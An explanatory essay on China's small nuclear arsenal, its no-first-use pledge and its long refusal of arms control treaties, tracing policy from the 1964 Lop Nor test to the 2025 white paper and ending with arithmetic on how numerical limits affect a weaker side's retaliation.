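# China's small nuclear arsenal, its no-first-use pledge and its distrust of arms control, with the lessons drawn for limits on AI

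## What did China build and promise, and why did it think a small force was enough?

On 16 October 1964 China exploded an atomic bomb at Lop Nor, a test site in the western region of Xinjiang, and became the fifth country with nuclear weapons, after the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France. For the next half century it kept an arsenal that was tiny compared with those of the two superpowers, promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and refused treaties that would have capped the arsenal's size. Its officials argued that such treaties would preserve the American and Soviet lead. Governments now face proposals to limit the power of AI systems. China again trails the United States in this field, and its nuclear record offers some evidence of how it might respond to such limits.

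### The test and the two promises

On the day of the test, the Government of the People's Republic of China (1964) published a statement giving American nuclear threats as its reason for testing. It complained of US submarines with nuclear missiles in the Taiwan Strait and the Gulf of Tonkin, and of nuclear submarines stationed in Japan. It also called the partial test ban of 1963 a fraud and complained that the United States had conducted several dozen underground tests since agreeing to it. The government added that China would not have needed nuclear weapons if the world had abolished them.

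Much of the statement objects to the nuclear powers' monopoly. "They have it and you don't, and so they are very haughty," the government wrote. It argued that once their opponents also had the bomb, the nuclear powers' threats would lose their force and abolition would become more likely, so building a new arsenal was a step towards disarmament. Foreign readers could reasonably doubt this reasoning, but the complaint about inequality was serious, and Chinese officials repeated it for decades.

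In the statement, China also pledged not to be the first to use nuclear weapons "at any time and under ...", a policy specialists call no first use. It invited every country to a summit on the complete prohibition and destruction of nuclear weapons. As a first step, it wanted the nuclear powers, and countries about to join them, to promise not to use the weapons against each other or against countries and zones without them.

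Premier Zhou Enlai explained the summit idea to a visiting British minister, Douglas Jay, less than three weeks later. According to the Wilson Center's *Record of Zhou Enlai's Discussion with British Minister* (1964), Zhou wanted every state to attend because he thought only pressure from countries without the bomb would make those that had it give up using it. He rejected the United Nations as the venue because the People's Republic had no seat there. He also did not want another small conference like the disarmament talks in Geneva, where a few states had met for years and agreed on nothing.

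China's other lasting promise is never to use nuclear weapons, or threaten to use them, against states that have none. *Assuring Assured Retaliation* (Cunningham and Fravel, 2015) dates this promise, like no first use, to 1964, although in that year's statement China proposed it as a commitment for all nuclear powers. In a 2006 defence white paper, which *China's Nuclear Doctrine* (Xia, 2016) quotes at length, the government explicitly took on the obligation itself, without conditions. *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (Cheng, 2025) notes that China restated both promises in November 2025. By then, according to US estimates, its arsenal had tripled in four years.

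Foreign officials have disagreed about how far to trust China's no-first-use pledge, but it was at least reflected in the country's military planning. Cunningham and Fravel found that writers in China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), describe only one kind of nuclear operation, a counterstrike after a nuclear attack on China. China also stored its warheads apart from its missiles, an arrangement poorly suited to a surprise attack.

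### How small the force was

China has never published the size of its arsenal, so every figure for it is an outside estimate. Atomic Archive's *Nuclear Warhead Stockpiles*, an online reference table, lists the three arsenals side by side. Its American numbers match the official ones in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024).

| Year | United States | Soviet Union / Russia | China | US warheads for each Chinese one |
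|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 31,139 | 6,144 | 5 | about 6,200 |
| 1975 | 27,519 | 19,235 | 180 | 153 |
| 1985 | 23,368 | 38,582 | 222 | 105 |
| 1995 | 10,904 | 18,179 | 234 | 47 |
| 2015 | 4,571 | 4,500 | 260 | 18 |

Other estimates for China are lower, with about 75 warheads and some tens of bombs a decade after the first test, and 151 warheads in 1985. Estimates for 2015 agree more closely, and *World Nuclear Forces*, from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, also gives about 260. These differences don't change the picture much. Between 1985 and 2015 the ratio of US to Chinese warheads fell about sixfold, nearly all of it because the US cut its stockpile by 80 per cent. China's stockpile grew by about a sixth.

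Kristensen and Norris (2013), in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013*, calculated that the world had built some 125,000 warheads since 1945. The United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) built 97 per cent of them, and China built about 610, or half of one per cent. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Modernizing from Behind* (2018), China still had fewer warheads after fifty years of work than the United States had in 1950.

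China was even weaker in missiles than in warheads. Its early missiles could hit the Soviet Far East and perhaps American bases in Asia. The DF-5, its first missile able to reach Washington or Moscow, entered service in 1981. So for seventeen years after its first nuclear test, China had no missile that could strike the American mainland, though American threats were its stated reason for building the bomb. It reportedly had four DF-5s in 1992 and about twenty later in that decade. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019) estimated that roughly 50 Chinese missiles could reach the continental United States in 2010. In 2015 the Pentagon counted 50 to 60 intercontinental missiles in all. *China's Nuclear Force Grows Big and Strong* (Weitz, 2015) pointed out that this was double the two dozen or so that analysts had long assumed.

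### What "enough" means

Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening a response that the attacker would not accept. The number of weapons this takes depends on how many the attacker could destroy first. A counterforce attack tries to destroy the other side's nuclear weapons before they can be launched, while a countervalue attack targets cities and industry. A country with twenty missiles in known places could lose them all in an effective counterforce attack and be left with no deterrent.

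Three ideas about the right size of a nuclear force recur in writing on China. The least demanding is minimum deterrence, the view that a few weapons able to strike back are enough. A joint glossary by American and Chinese experts defines it as threatening the lowest level of damage that will prevent an attack, with as few weapons as possible. The most demanding, despite its name, is limited deterrence. It requires enough weapons of enough kinds to fight a limited nuclear war, responding to the enemy at each stage of escalation to deny it a victory. That calls for short-range battlefield weapons, accurate missiles for counterforce strikes, and a command system that keeps working under nuclear attack.

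Assured retaliation lies between the two and much closer to the first. A country that follows it keeps the smallest force that can survive a first strike and do unacceptable damage in return. This is so similar to minimum deterrence that many writers use the terms interchangeably. SIPRI, for example, has called China's strategy minimum deterrence.

*China's Search for Assured Retaliation* (Fravel and Medeiros, 2010) distinguishes China's strategy from minimum deterrence. In its account, minimum deterrence implies both a particular small number of weapons and cities as the target. China never committed itself to a number, and its military textbooks list enemy forces and transport networks as targets alongside urban industry, with the aim of shocking the enemy into ending the war. Striking military targets after absorbing a nuclear attack is very different from a disarming first strike, but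 it does not fit the standard definition of minimum deterrence either.

Assured retaliation requires China to be able to hit back, but it doesn't set the size of the force. If the opponent's missiles become more accurate, or it builds missile defences that can shoot down part of the reply, the smallest adequate force gets bigger even though China's policy hasn't changed. Some growth is therefore to be expected under assured retaliation, and the argument has to be about how much. Someone who reads the policy as minimum deterrence will instead see any growth as a break with the past.

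Both concepts differ from assured destruction, the certainty of wrecking the other society, which Washington and Moscow wanted in the Cold War. Deng Xiaoping, who led China from the late 1970s, set a far lower standard. He told Canada's prime minister in 1983 that if the superpowers wanted to destroy China, "they themselves will also suffer some retaliation."

### Thirty years of accepted danger

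China's small nuclear force is hard to explain because China could not be certain of hitting back after a first strike. Taylor Fravel, a political scientist at MIT, and Evan Medeiros, a China specialist who had moved from the RAND Corporation to the US National Security Council, started from that fact. They argue that for more than three decades a determined first strike might have disarmed China, and that its leaders tolerated this risk.

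Crews had to roll most of China's missiles out of caves, stand them upright and pump in liquid fuel before launch. The DF-5s sat in fixed silos and took the longest to fuel. China's bombers had no shelters, were seldom on alert, and could fly no farther than Japan or the Russian Far East. Its single missile submarine made no deterrent patrols before a refit in the mid-1990s. China had no early-warning system for incoming missiles, and a first strike could have knocked out the radios that carried orders to the launch crews. China did not hurry to build a robust deterrent even after the Soviet Union openly threatened its nuclear facilities in the summer of 1969.

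China also didn't make up for its small numbers with better planning. It faced Soviet armoured divisions to its north, but for twenty years it wrote no operational doctrine for its nuclear weapons. By contrast, the Soviet Union under Khrushchev planned to use nuclear weapons first to offset the lower quality of its infantry, and the United States developed battlefield nuclear weapons because it was outnumbered in central Europe. Fravel and Medeiros present the Chinese case as a problem for structural realism, which explains what states do by the balance of power around them and would predict that a threatened country cares a great deal about whether its deterrent works.

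Earlier scholars had often explained China's small arsenal by saying that its leaders thought a few weapons were enough, but their evidence for that belief was the small arsenal itself. Fravel and Medeiros looked for evidence of the leaders' views that did not depend on the size of the force. They used Chinese-language sources, some newly available, including successive editions of the PLA's textbooks on strategy and campaigns. They also used the memoirs, chronologies and selected military works of leaders including Mao Zedong, Deng, Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who helped to run the weapons programme, and General Zhang Aiping, defence minister for most of the 1980s. They acknowledge that such sources remain scarce, especially on nuclear matters.

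From these papers they draw two explanations, the leaders' beliefs and the state of the institutions beneath them.

#### What the leaders believed

Mao and Deng saw two uses for nuclear weapons: deterring a nuclear attack on China and stopping other countries from bullying it with nuclear threats. Mao wrote in 1950, during the Korean War, that if the Americans dropped atomic bombs, China could only let them because it had none of its own. In 1956 he told colleagues that a country that did not want to be bullied could not do without "this thing". Neither man saw nuclear weapons as a means of winning wars. Mao held that people, not weapons, decide wars, and Marshal Ye Jianying pointed out in 1961 that terrain and weather restricted where an army could use atomic weapons.

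A country that wants nuclear weapons only to deter nuclear attack has little reason to own many. A few months after China's first test, Mao told the American journalist Edgar Snow that China did not want too many: "To have a few is just fine." He reportedly told a French visitor in 1967 that once he had six, nobody could bomb his cities. In 1978 Deng told Chile's foreign minister that China would stop developing such weapons when it had the power to counterattack. That same year he set the rule that future forces should be "few but capable".

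These remarks may not be fully reliable, because many were made to foreigners, and the leader of a weak nuclear power has good reason to tell visitors that weakness does not matter. The internal record is thinner but consistent with them. In 1981 Zhang put survival and quick preparation first, left precision for later, and said China should not compare its numbers with the enemy's. Five years later, with no foreign audience to impress, he told the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, that China's weapons were few and poor beside those of others but could strike back.

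What the record lacks is any reasoning about how much would do. Fravel and Medeiros found nothing to suggest that Mao or Deng had views on what a credible second strike would require, and no leader seems to have said how much damage a superpower would find unacceptable. The threshold must have been low in their minds, since the force was so small. (At this point the argument leans on force size again, which is what its authors set out to avoid.)

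Scholars disagree about when China could first be sure of retaliating. Xia puts it at 1995, when the army finished the "underground Great Wall", a network of deep tunnels for missiles and crews that the party leadership had ordered in 1979. Fravel and Medeiros say "arguably" by 2010, after China had deployed road-mobile missiles. On either date, China spent decades hoping for assured retaliation while relying on an attacker's doubt that it could destroy every missile.

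#### What the institutions could not do

The other explanation is that China had few officers trained to turn such general ideas into plans. The Cultural Revolution, the political upheaval that Mao launched in 1966, closed or emptied the army's academies. The Academy of Military Sciences had 1,000 staff before it began and an authorised strength of 300 by 1969. A generation of officers got no formal education in strategy. The Second Artillery, the branch that looked after the nuclear missiles, set up its first research office at headquarters in 1978. In the mid-1980s, more than twenty years after the test at Lop Nor, it produced what was probably the PLA's first systematic study of nuclear operations. Weapons scientists instead translated Mao's and Deng's remarks into orders for missiles.

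Secrecy, ideology and an official aversion to deterrence also made it harder for China to work out how much of it was needed. Many Second Artillery officers could not tell their families what they specialised in. As members of a party army, officers could develop the leaders' thought but not question it. The Chinese word for deterrence, *weishe*, combines characters for military might and intimidation, so Chinese strategists long regarded deterrence as something aggressive that Western powers did. In the 1980s officials debated whether China should go on opposing it in public. They decided to use the word among themselves and condemn the policy abroad, and did so until 1996.

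#### Was it simply poverty?

Fravel and Medeiros argue that a lack of money and technology does not fully explain why China had so few weapons, though it may have mattered early on, and perhaps for the large and complicated DF-5. Official defence spending was between 14 and 26 per cent of the government's budget from 1967 to 1982. By the 1970s China had already designed and deployed two shorter-range missiles, the DF-3 and DF-4, that it could have produced in series to aim at the Soviet Union, but it added to them only slowly. By its own account, it also developed a neutron bomb by the mid-1980s, a low-yield weapon suited to stopping columns of Soviet tanks, but never deployed it.

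The best evidence on why the nuclear force stayed small comes from after the Cold War, when the constraints loosened. The economy boomed, military budgets rose steeply, and the PLA, with its academies rebuilt, rewrote nearly all of its doctrine for conventional war. Between the mid-to-late 1990s and 2010, it went from a few hundred conventionally armed missiles to perhaps 1,500, while the nuclear force grew slowly, to somewhere between 121 and 160 deployed warheads in 2009. If poverty or a shortage of trained staff had been holding the number of warheads down, it should have jumped. Its slow growth suggests that the leaders' beliefs explain the size of the force better than the other explanations do. The lack of institutions better explains why the nuclear doctrine stayed so thin.

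China believed for fifty years that a small force was enough, but such a belief can change or prove to have depended on circumstances. Fravel and Medeiros's history explains why the force was small for so long, but it does not show that the force would stay small. They wrote in 2010 that they saw little sign of plans for more than 500 warheads, a level that China had passed by 2024, according to US estimates.

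### Four Chinese schools

Chinese experts disagree on what to call the strategy. Liping Xia, a professor of international relations at Tongji University in Shanghai, sorted them into four schools in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Xia thinks the actual doctrine is a product of all four.

The self-defensive school is closest to the government's own wording. Sun Xiangli, of the Institute of Applied Physics and Computational Mathematics in Beijing, describes a strategy of no first use, a limited but effective force and support for disarmament. The government adopted nearly the same language in its 2006 white paper, the first official account of China's nuclear strategy, published forty-two years after the country's first nuclear test. It called the strategy "self-defensive" and said it wanted a "lean and effective" force.

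A second group uses the American term "minimum deterrence", partly to make itself understood at meetings with Americans. One member, Major General Yao Yunzhu of the Academy of Military Science, says that China keeps a minimum arsenal for retaliation only, and that it neither offers allies the protection of its nuclear weapons nor asks for anyone else's. Xia takes this view too, but adds that China started from plain resistance to nuclear blackmail and arrived at minimum deterrence over time.

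Li Bin of Tsinghua University thinks the translation is misleading and prefers "counter-nuclear coercion". He argues that Americans generally regard deterrence as defensive, while Chinese critics have seen it as a form of bullying, so the American label obscures the purpose of Chinese policy. In Li's view, China has nuclear weapons to prevent anyone from coercing it with nuclear threats. Mao's remarks fit this reading fairly well.

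Unlike the other schools, the limited deterrence school wants China to do more than it does. Xia's Chinese example is Gao Yan, a writer on military affairs, who argued in 2004 that American nuclear threats over Taiwan called for a move to "comprehensive" deterrence. The piece appeared on Tianya, an internet forum, which suggests that Gao was not close to those in power. The idea had better-placed supporters in the 1990s. Alastair Iain Johnston, an American political scientist, documented a debate among Chinese strategists about acquiring the means to fight a limited nuclear war. According to Fravel and Medeiros, the civilian leadership and senior nuclear scientists decided against the proposal, but the outcome might have been different if the Second Artillery had had more influence.

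Apart from that fourth group, the disagreement is mostly about names. Cunningham and Fravel list half a dozen labels that Chinese scholars use and judge that they all mean basically the same thing, though they acknowledge differences over how many weapons would have to survive an attack. Wu Riqiang, for instance, speaks of "first-strike uncertainty", and a force that only has to leave an attacker unsure can be smaller than one that must be certain to get through.

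### Enough for what?

None of this explains why China refused limits on its arsenal, and if anything it suggests China should have accepted them. A government that thinks a few weapons are enough loses nothing by promising to stop at a few, and could gain a lot if its rivals must cut their arsenals to the same level. If every nuclear power had been limited to 1,000 warheads in 1985, the United States would have had to scrap more than 22,000 and the Soviet Union more than 37,000, while China could have quadrupled its force and still complied.

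In 1981, explaining why China had nuclear weapons at all, Deng said, "We will have more if they have more." This suggests that the right number depended on what other countries built, rather than being fixed at a few. The same reasoning supports getting the others to agree to build less, but for decades China turned down the treaties on offer. Its doctrine left room to sign them, so it must have had other reasons for refusing.

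## Why did China say that nuclear treaties would keep it weak?

Chinese officials made three claims against the nuclear treaties they refused. They said the treaties were unfair, because countries with thousands of weapons were writing rules for countries with few or none, and dangerous, because they would leave China exposed to powers that had threatened it. They also said that the countries with the largest arsenals had to cut first. The officials usually combined these claims, but each would require a different remedy. One limit for everybody would be fair, for example, but it might still endanger the weakest party. The demand that others cut first also commits China to following if they do.

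### The test ban of 1963

On 25 July 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed on the Partial Test Ban Treaty in Moscow. It banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but allowed them underground. All three countries had been testing in the atmosphere for years, while China had not yet tested a bomb. China carried out its first test fifteen months later, on a tower in the desert. The treaty would have forbidden that test if China had signed it.

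The Chinese government replied on 31 July, calling the treaty "a big fraud to fool the people of the world" (quoted in *Communist China's Attitude Towards Nuclear Tests*, *China Quarterly*, 1965). On the day of its own test, China repeated the charge and added that the treaty consolidated the monopoly of three nuclear powers and tied "the hands and feet of all peace-loving countries".

China's counter-proposal went much further than the treaty. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Chinese Government Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction*, every country would promise not to use, make, test or stockpile nuclear weapons, and would destroy those it had. The first steps would include closing all foreign military bases, ending all tests, including underground ones, and setting up nuclear-free zones, one of them covering the United States, the Soviet Union, China and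 Japan. Two days later Zhou Enlai wrote to the world's heads of government, proposing that they meet to discuss the plan.

Few governments can have expected the superpowers to accept China's proposal for a total ban. S. Sinha of India's foreign ministry thought it was tactical. *Brief Analysis of the propagandist statements on disarmament and nuclear-free zone* (Sinha, 1964) argued that China wanted to discredit the limited treaty and to justify building its own bomb when the world failed to agree on a total ban. Sinha was not neutral, since India had lost a border war to China in 1962, but he had good evidence. In October 1963 China's foreign minister, Chen Yi, told Japanese journalists that nuclear weapons were "a mark of a first-class power" and that China needed to test for its prestige.

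But the complaint about underground testing had some substance, because the treaty did not slow the testing countries down. Ireland's prime minister, Charles Haughey, told the United Nations General Assembly in 1982 that there had been about 500 tests between 1945 and 1963, and some 800 since (*8th Plenary Meeting*, 1982). The 800 include China's own. Wu Riqiang, a Chinese nuclear scholar, wrote for Lawfare, an American national security site, that the test ban profoundly affected how China saw arms control. In Wu's account, the Chinese concluded that the superpowers would test as much as they needed and then write treaties to stop others from doing so.

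China seems unlikely to have signed even a better treaty. In November 1964 the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, made it clear that China would not join even a ban that covered underground tests. China had set off a nuclear explosion at Lop Nor a month earlier and now had its own testing programme to protect.

China also objected for a reason unrelated to weapons. The rival Nationalist government on Taiwan signed the treaty on 23 August 1963. A week later the *People's Daily* wrote that if Beijing had signed too, it would have fallen into a "two Chinas" trap, "bringing untold humiliation to the great Chinese people". The *China Quarterly* article treats this as sufficient reason for China never to accept the treaty. But this objection cannot explain the original refusal, which came more than three weeks before Taiwan signed.

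### Three memoranda to Moscow

By the time of the test ban, China had been protesting for almost a year against any agreement that would deny it the bomb. In October 1957 the Soviet Union had agreed to help it with new military technology. According to China, this help was to include a sample atomic bomb and technical data for making one, but the Soviet government cancelled the agreement in June 1959. Soviet specialists left China in the summer of 1960. In August 1962 the Soviet government told China privately that it was discussing a ban on the spread of nuclear weapons with Dean Rusk, the American secretary of state.

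China answered with memoranda on 3 September and 20 October 1962 and on 6 June 1963. It made their substance public that August, after the test ban. Thomas Hughes (1963) summarised China's memoranda for Rusk in *Soviet Attitude Toward Chinese Communist Acquisition Of A Nuclear-Weapons Capability*, a classified memorandum from the US State Department's intelligence bureau. China had told Moscow that it could not tolerate a Soviet-American treaty "depriving the Chinese people of their right" to resist American nuclear threats, and that it would state its position publicly if the two countries concluded one. Sinha quotes another line from the memoranda, in which China warned the Soviet government not to "act for China" by pledging that China would not make nuclear weapons.

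China's claim that treaties were dangerous is plainest in these memoranda. China had no bomb, it believed that the United States had threatened it with nuclear attack, and two other countries were discussing whether it might ever have one. The Soviet government replied that China did not need a bomb. On 3 August 1963 it said that Soviet missiles protected every socialist country, and on 21 August it added that two or three Chinese bombs would strain China's economy and draw more American bombs onto Chinese targets. A Chinese spokesman said it was chauvinistic to think that all socialist countries depended on Soviet weapons for their survival.

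China had reason not to rely on the Soviet promise. The Soviet government had said its protection was enough provided the socialist countries were "regarded as a single whole". Hughes took this as an implied threat to withdraw the protection from China. Six years later, the Soviet Union was threatening China's nuclear facilities.

The evidence that the treaties were aimed at China is mixed. When Beijing's radio said that the test ban was meant "to bind China hand and foot", the State Department denied any collusion with Moscow and called the charge propaganda, as NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. Rejects China's Collusion Charge* reported on 16 August 1963. Less than a month later, Hughes told Rusk that the test ban did nothing to slow the Chinese programme, since China had not signed, but put "some onus" on China for continuing. He also thought several Soviet disarmament proposals since 1956 looked like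 attempts to keep China from getting nuclear weapons. One of them, which the Soviet foreign minister Andrei Gromyko put to the United Nations in September 1962, would have let only the United States and the Soviet Union keep a limited number of missiles in the first stages of disarmament. In July 1963, someone told Khrushchev they hoped broader arms control would come before China had the bomb, and Khrushchev agreed.

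So China's suspicion was partly right, at least about Moscow. A treaty that allowed only two countries to have missiles would have been unequal by its own terms.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The agreement that China had warned Moscow against, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, was signed in 1968. The treaty lets countries that had exploded a nuclear weapon before 1 January 1967 keep their weapons for the time being, as "nuclear-weapon states". All other members promise never to acquire any. In return, every member promises to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament, with no deadline.

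Because China had already tested nuclear weapons, signing would have made it one of five countries whose arsenals the treaty recognised, with no duty to limit their size. The argument from danger, which had been strong in 1962, no longer applied, because the treaty could not take away a bomb that China already had. Yet China did not join until 1992.

China still objected to the treaty's division of states into those allowed nuclear weapons and those forbidden them. It had justified its own bomb as a way to break a nuclear monopoly, so it could hardly help stop other countries from building theirs. It had also spent years telling poorer countries that Washington and Moscow had no right to decide such things for them. China was outside the United Nations until 1971, so it had no part in the General Assembly's discussion of the draft.

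When China took its seat at the United Nations, it held to the same position. *Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking*, a collection by Chinese experts, describes Qiao Guanhua's first speech there for the People's Republic. Qiao asked the superpowers to promise no first use, and called this "a strict test of their genuine desire for disarmament." China had already made that promise, so it had nothing more to give up, while the United States relied on the threat of first use to defend its allies.

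### The memory of the unequal treaties

Western writers often explain China's attitude by pointing to the "unequal treaties", the Chinese name for agreements that foreign powers imposed on the Qing empire, usually after defeating it or threatening to. The first was the Treaty of Nanjing, which ended the Opium War with Britain in 1842 and gave Britain Hong Kong. Under this and later treaties, China opened ports to foreign trade, lost the power to set its own tariffs, and let foreigners in China answer to their own courts. China had signed all of them, so in Chinese memory a signature does not show that a treaty was fair or that China was free to refuse it.

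The Diplomat's *Will Trump's Arms Control Dreams for China Come True* (2020) argues that an agreement that locked in American superiority would face huge opposition inside China because it would remind people of those treaties. The Carnegie Endowment (2020) described a related and long-standing Chinese suspicion that strong countries impose arms control and weak ones accept it. It warned that American threats to outspend China in an arms race would only confirm that suspicion.

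The comparison probably explains why the charge of unfairness is popular in China better than it explains why the government refused any particular treaty. Chinese officials seem to have made little use of it in their main statements on nuclear limits. It is absent from the foreign minister's long 1982 speech setting out China's terms, from a 2020 interview with the head of the ministry's arms control department, and from the nuclear chapter of the 2025 white paper, though the warning to Moscow not to "act for China" is similar in spirit.

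The comparison also fits some treaties better than others. The Qing treaties bound China and left the other side free. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also divides its members into two classes, but China is in the privileged one. A treaty that set the same limit for every country would not be unequal in this sense, though it might still be a bad deal for China. Alongside the historical reason, *The Diplomat* gives a simpler one: China's military position has improved steadily since the 1990s, and a country that is catching up has little to gain from freezing the gap.

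### Half, then more than half, then parity

China first stated concrete conditions for joining nuclear reductions on 11 June 1982, when its foreign minister, Huang Hua, addressed a special session of the UN General Assembly on disarmament. Earlier that morning, Haughey had asked the nuclear powers for a two-year freeze, an agreement under which each side stays at its present level. Huang said history showed that the side in the lead "would seek to freeze the status quo" to protect its advantage, and that the side behind would try to catch up. He was talking about how the superpowers treated each other, since one of them was then calling for a freeze and the other for reductions. But his remark amounts to a general theory of arms control, in which China would clearly see itself as the side behind.

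Huang then proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, improving and manufacturing nuclear weapons, and cut all types of them, along with their missiles and bombers, by 50 per cent. After that, China would join the other nuclear states in ending development and production, and would reduce its own arsenal "according to an agreed scale and procedure". Chinese writers later called this proposal "three stops and one reduction". *Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking* describes China as willing "to do the same" as the superpowers, which makes the offer sound more definite than it was, because Huang gave no figure for China's cuts.

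The speech shows what Chinese officials meant by fairness. Huang wanted every country, large or small, to have an equal say in disarmament, but not an equal burden. Huang asked whether the strong should disarm to make the weak safer or everyone should cut equally and at once, and plainly favoured making the strong go first. If every country had halved its stockpile in 1985, China would have been left with 111 warheads and the United States would still have had 105 times as many.

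The offer was also quite generous by later standards. Halving the superpowers' arsenals would, on the same 1985 figures, have left the United States with about 11,700 warheads and the Soviet Union with about 19,300, against China's 222. China was offering to stop building and begin negotiating its own cuts while the United States still had more than fifty times as many warheads.

The superpowers then did much of what Huang had asked. By 1995 both stockpiles were a little under half their 1985 size. The Soviet Union had stopped testing in 1990 and the United States in 1992, although both countries went on improving their weapons. China did not join in and was still testing. Garrett and Glaser's *Chinese perspectives on nuclear arms control* (1995) pointed out that no international agreement restrained China from modernising or expanding its nuclear force, while agreements did restrain the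 United States and Russia.

China had changed its conditions in the meantime. During the 1980s its diplomats began to ask for stockpiles to be "drastically" reduced, the word used in *Committee debate towards fewer weapons hope*, a report of a United Nations debate. Other countries can measure a 50 per cent cut, but China could keep saying that a cut was not yet drastic. By 1995 it had more conditions, according to the American nuclear expert Brad Roberts, who is quoted in the Washington Free Beacon's *China's Great Nuclear Wall*. Before China would consider disarmament, the United States and Russia had to go "far beyond START II numbers", give up tactical nuclear weapons and missile defence, and join a no-first-use pledge. START II, which they had signed in 1993, would have limited each to between 3,000 and 3,500 deployed strategic (long-range) warheads.

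The *Free Beacon*, a conservative outlet, concludes that China was never interested. The sequence of demands partly supports this, since China asked for more after the superpowers had done much of what it first asked. Chinese officials could answer that the United States still had 47 warheads for each Chinese one, and that a 50 per cent cut would not remove the threat that missile defences posed to a small force. But the change in China's demands does rule out the idea that it had one fixed condition and was simply waiting for the superpowers to meet it.

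China stated this condition in its most extreme form in July 2020. The Trump administration wanted China to join talks with Russia on a successor to New START, the 2010 treaty that allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Fu Cong, head of the foreign ministry's arms control department, said that if the United States agreed to shrink its arsenal to the size of China's, "China will be happy to participate the next day." He added, as CNN (2020) reported, "we know that's not going to happen." The Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Russian Arms Control Working Groups Meet* put the American total at about 6,000 warheads, including retired ones, and the Chinese total at roughly 300. Fu was asking for a cut of about 95 per cent before talks began. In effect, he was demanding a shared ceiling, one upper limit for all parties, set at the size of the smallest arsenal.

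Fu made all three claims in October, in the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Director-General FU Cong's Interview with Kommersant* (2020). He said the arsenals were so unequal that there was no "fair and equitable basis" for China to join. A country with few weapons and no allies as strong as those of Britain and France, he added, needed a "certain degree of ambiguity" about how many it had, especially when the United States was building missile defences and planned to put new missiles near China. The United States would first have to reduce its arsenal to a comparable level, which Fu did not expect to see, "maybe not in my lifetime".

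The remark about ambiguity is hard to reconcile with the 1982 speech, in which Huang said that disarmament agreements should provide for strict international verification, with sanctions for violations. Fu would not confirm even an approximate number. The two positions are compatible only if verification applies to the large arsenals long before it applies to China's, which may be part of why China wants to go last. Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States* traces this secrecy to the decades when China relied on attackers not knowing how many weapons it had.

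Fu also thought the invitation was a trick to give Washington a pretext for leaving New START. According to War on the Rocks, many Chinese analysts agreed and expected the Americans to blame China for the treaty's collapse. Fu was still willing to discuss no first use, missile defence and ways to reduce the risk of war, as long as nobody asked China to accept a numerical limit.

### "Neither reasonable nor realistic"

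China's position has changed little since then, although its arsenal has grown a great deal. In August 2025 President Trump said he wanted denuclearisation talks with Russia and China. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, replied that it was "neither reasonable nor realistic" to ask China to join the other two, and that the country with the world's biggest arsenal should make drastic cuts first. The Hill's *China flips the script on nuclear arms control* (2025), an opinion piece by the China critic Gordon Chang, notes that Guo presumably meant the United States, though Russia's arsenal is larger. It gives estimates of 4,380 warheads for Russia, 3,708 for the United States and 500 for China. On those figures the United States had about seven warheads for every Chinese one, down from more than fifty in 1982, when China offered to join.

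Three months later, China's State Council Information Office published *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), the government's first white paper on the subject in twenty years. It says that the countries with the largest arsenals have "special and primary responsibilities" and should make "drastic and substantive reductions" that are verifiable, irreversible and legally binding. It adds that all nuclear-weapon states should join the negotiations "when conditions are ripe". President Hu Jintao had already used the phrases about drastic reductions and ripe conditions at the United Nations in 2009, as the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Statement of the Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Nuclear Disarmament* (2009) records. Neither document says what would make conditions ripe. Fu's standard of a comparable level was demanding, but it made clear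 to other governments what China wanted.

The white paper also repeats the argument that openness could endanger China. The government writes that each country should decide how open to be based on its own security, and that openness about intentions matters most at present. It also says that no single set of risk-reduction measures could suit all the nuclear powers. In *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, an analysis for the Union of Concerned Scientists, Robert Rust (2025) interprets this position as a refusal to disclose what nuclear weapons China has or where it keeps them.

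Some of this distrust may soften. Wu (2025), in *Keeping Pace with the Times*, describes a Chinese tradition of arms control that suits the weaker party, in which China protects the modernisation of its armed forces, puts military capability ahead of reassuring others, and keeps secrets. Wu thinks this tradition faces new challenges as the arsenal grows. Rust, who discusses the article, expects that a China more confident of surviving a first strike could do more to reassure other countries and take part in reducing nuclear risks. This would change China's position on safety measures, but not on the number of weapons.

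The American and Russian cuts that China asks for have become less likely. New START expired on 5 February 2026, and no treaty now caps the two countries' long-range nuclear forces. According to Asia Times, this had not happened since the 1970s. Washington had not wanted to be bound by a treaty that left China out, which is close to what Fu had predicted. Yet China could have stayed within the treaty's numerical limits. The treaty allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads, and Rust (2025), in *Could China's New Nuclear Weapons Signal a New Era of Arms Control*, counted 24 deployed Chinese warheads four months before it expired.

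## How can a limit on numbers hurt the side with fewer weapons?

New START's ceiling was so far above what China had deployed that China could have signed and still built more. A limit close to China's existing level would not hurt it at first either, but if the United States later improved its forces, China could no longer respond by adding weapons. How much that matters depends on how many Chinese weapons would reach their targets after an American first strike.

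### The arithmetic of hitting back

The number of weapons a country can land in retaliation is the product of three quantities:

weapons delivered = weapons held × share surviving the first strike × share getting past missile defence

Suppose, for illustration, that the weaker side has 200 nuclear weapons, a fifth of them survive a first strike, and half of the survivors get through the stronger side's defences. Then 200 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 20 weapons get through. If the stronger side improves its defences so that only a quarter of the survivors get through, the number falls to 10, and the weaker side needs 400 weapons to get back to 20. A freeze at 200 would stop the weaker side from building the extra weapons, even though the stronger side could still build interceptors.

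Setbacks compound because the quantities are multiplied together. If the stronger side also gets better at finding missiles, so that a tenth survive instead of a fifth, only 5 weapons arrive, and the weaker side would need 800 for the original 20 to arrive. The stronger side can make these improvements without adding any nuclear weapons.

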